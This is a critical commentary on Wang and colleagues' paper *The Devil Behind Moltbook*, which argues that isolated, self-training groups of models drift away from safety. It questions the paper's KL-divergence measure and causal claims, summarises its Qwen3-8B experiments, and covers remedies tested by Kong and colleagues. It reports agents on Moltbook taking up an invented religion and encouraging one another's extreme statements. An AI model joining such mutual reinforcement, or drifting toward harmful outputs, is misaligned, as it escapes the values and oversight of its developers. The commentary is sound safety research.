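Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a group of models cannot keep training itself, remain isolated and stay safe. They represent safety as an ideal distribution of outputs, the one that human values would call for. Isolation means that each round depends only on the models' current state. The argument then has three steps:

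1. The models' information about the ideal distribution cannot increase, because nothing new about it enters.
2. Each round trains on a finite sample, so it often misses rare behaviours, as in model collapse.
3. Behaviours that are absent from the training data, along with anything similar to them, tend to become rarer still.

The first step is a theorem, but it proves only that information cannot increase. A loop that copied its members perfectly would lose no information. The decline depends on the third step, which is an assumption. It is reasonable for some rare behaviours, such as refusing an unusual kind of dangerous request, but less reasonable for a common habit, which every sample would contain.

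A model can also lose information about human values without acquiring harmful ones. In Wang and colleagues' theory, probability can either move to unsafe outputs or concentrate on a few safe ones, an outcome they call "safe-mode collapse".

The KL divergence used to measure distance from safety does not separate harmful replies from a lack of variety among safe ones. Suppose the ideal is to give four safe replies equally often. A model that gives one of them 97% of the time and the other three 1% each is 2.08 units from the ideal. A model that gives each safe reply 20% of the time and a harmful one the remaining 20% is only 0.22 units away. By this measure, the first model is about nine times further from safety, even though all its replies are safe.

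Isolation from outside information removes protection against drift, but the direction of the drift depends on what the learners favour. In a chain of Bayesian learners, the same loss of information that erases a good starting habit also erases a bad one that the prior opposes.

In the experiments, two kinds of system built on Qwen3-8B trained or updated themselves for 20 rounds. One used reinforcement learning, with one agent writing questions and another answering them. The harmfulness of its answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and its TruthfulQA score fell. The other, which stored lessons in memory, became vulnerable to attack more slowly but lost truthfulness faster.

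These results show that safety can decline in such systems, but not that isolation caused the decline. Testing that would require a comparison with systems given the same training plus outside information about safety. The assistants in *SEABENCH* received outside feedback and still developed safety failures, which suggests that what the feedback covers matters as much as whether assistants receive any.

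The researchers also describe conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents took up an invented religion called "Crustafarianism" and encouraged one another's extreme statements. These are selected examples of agents influencing each other in conversation, and they don't show what retraining would do.

Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies, including outside checkers, periodic returns to an earlier version, and more variety. Returning to an earlier version limits new drift but restores any fault that version already had. Variety may be hard to maintain. To increase it, they propose making the models choose words more randomly and occasionally adding outside data. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested similar measures on groups of models that talked to one another without retraining.

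Choosing words more randomly made the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, 36 times as large, but its conversations moved less far in meaning from their starting point. Neither mixing model families nor introducing outside ideas every 30 rounds reliably broadened the conversations. Kong and colleagues measured the range of meanings, not harm, and they introduced outside ideas only briefly. A steady supply of outside ideas might work better, especially if they concerned the behaviour that needed correcting.
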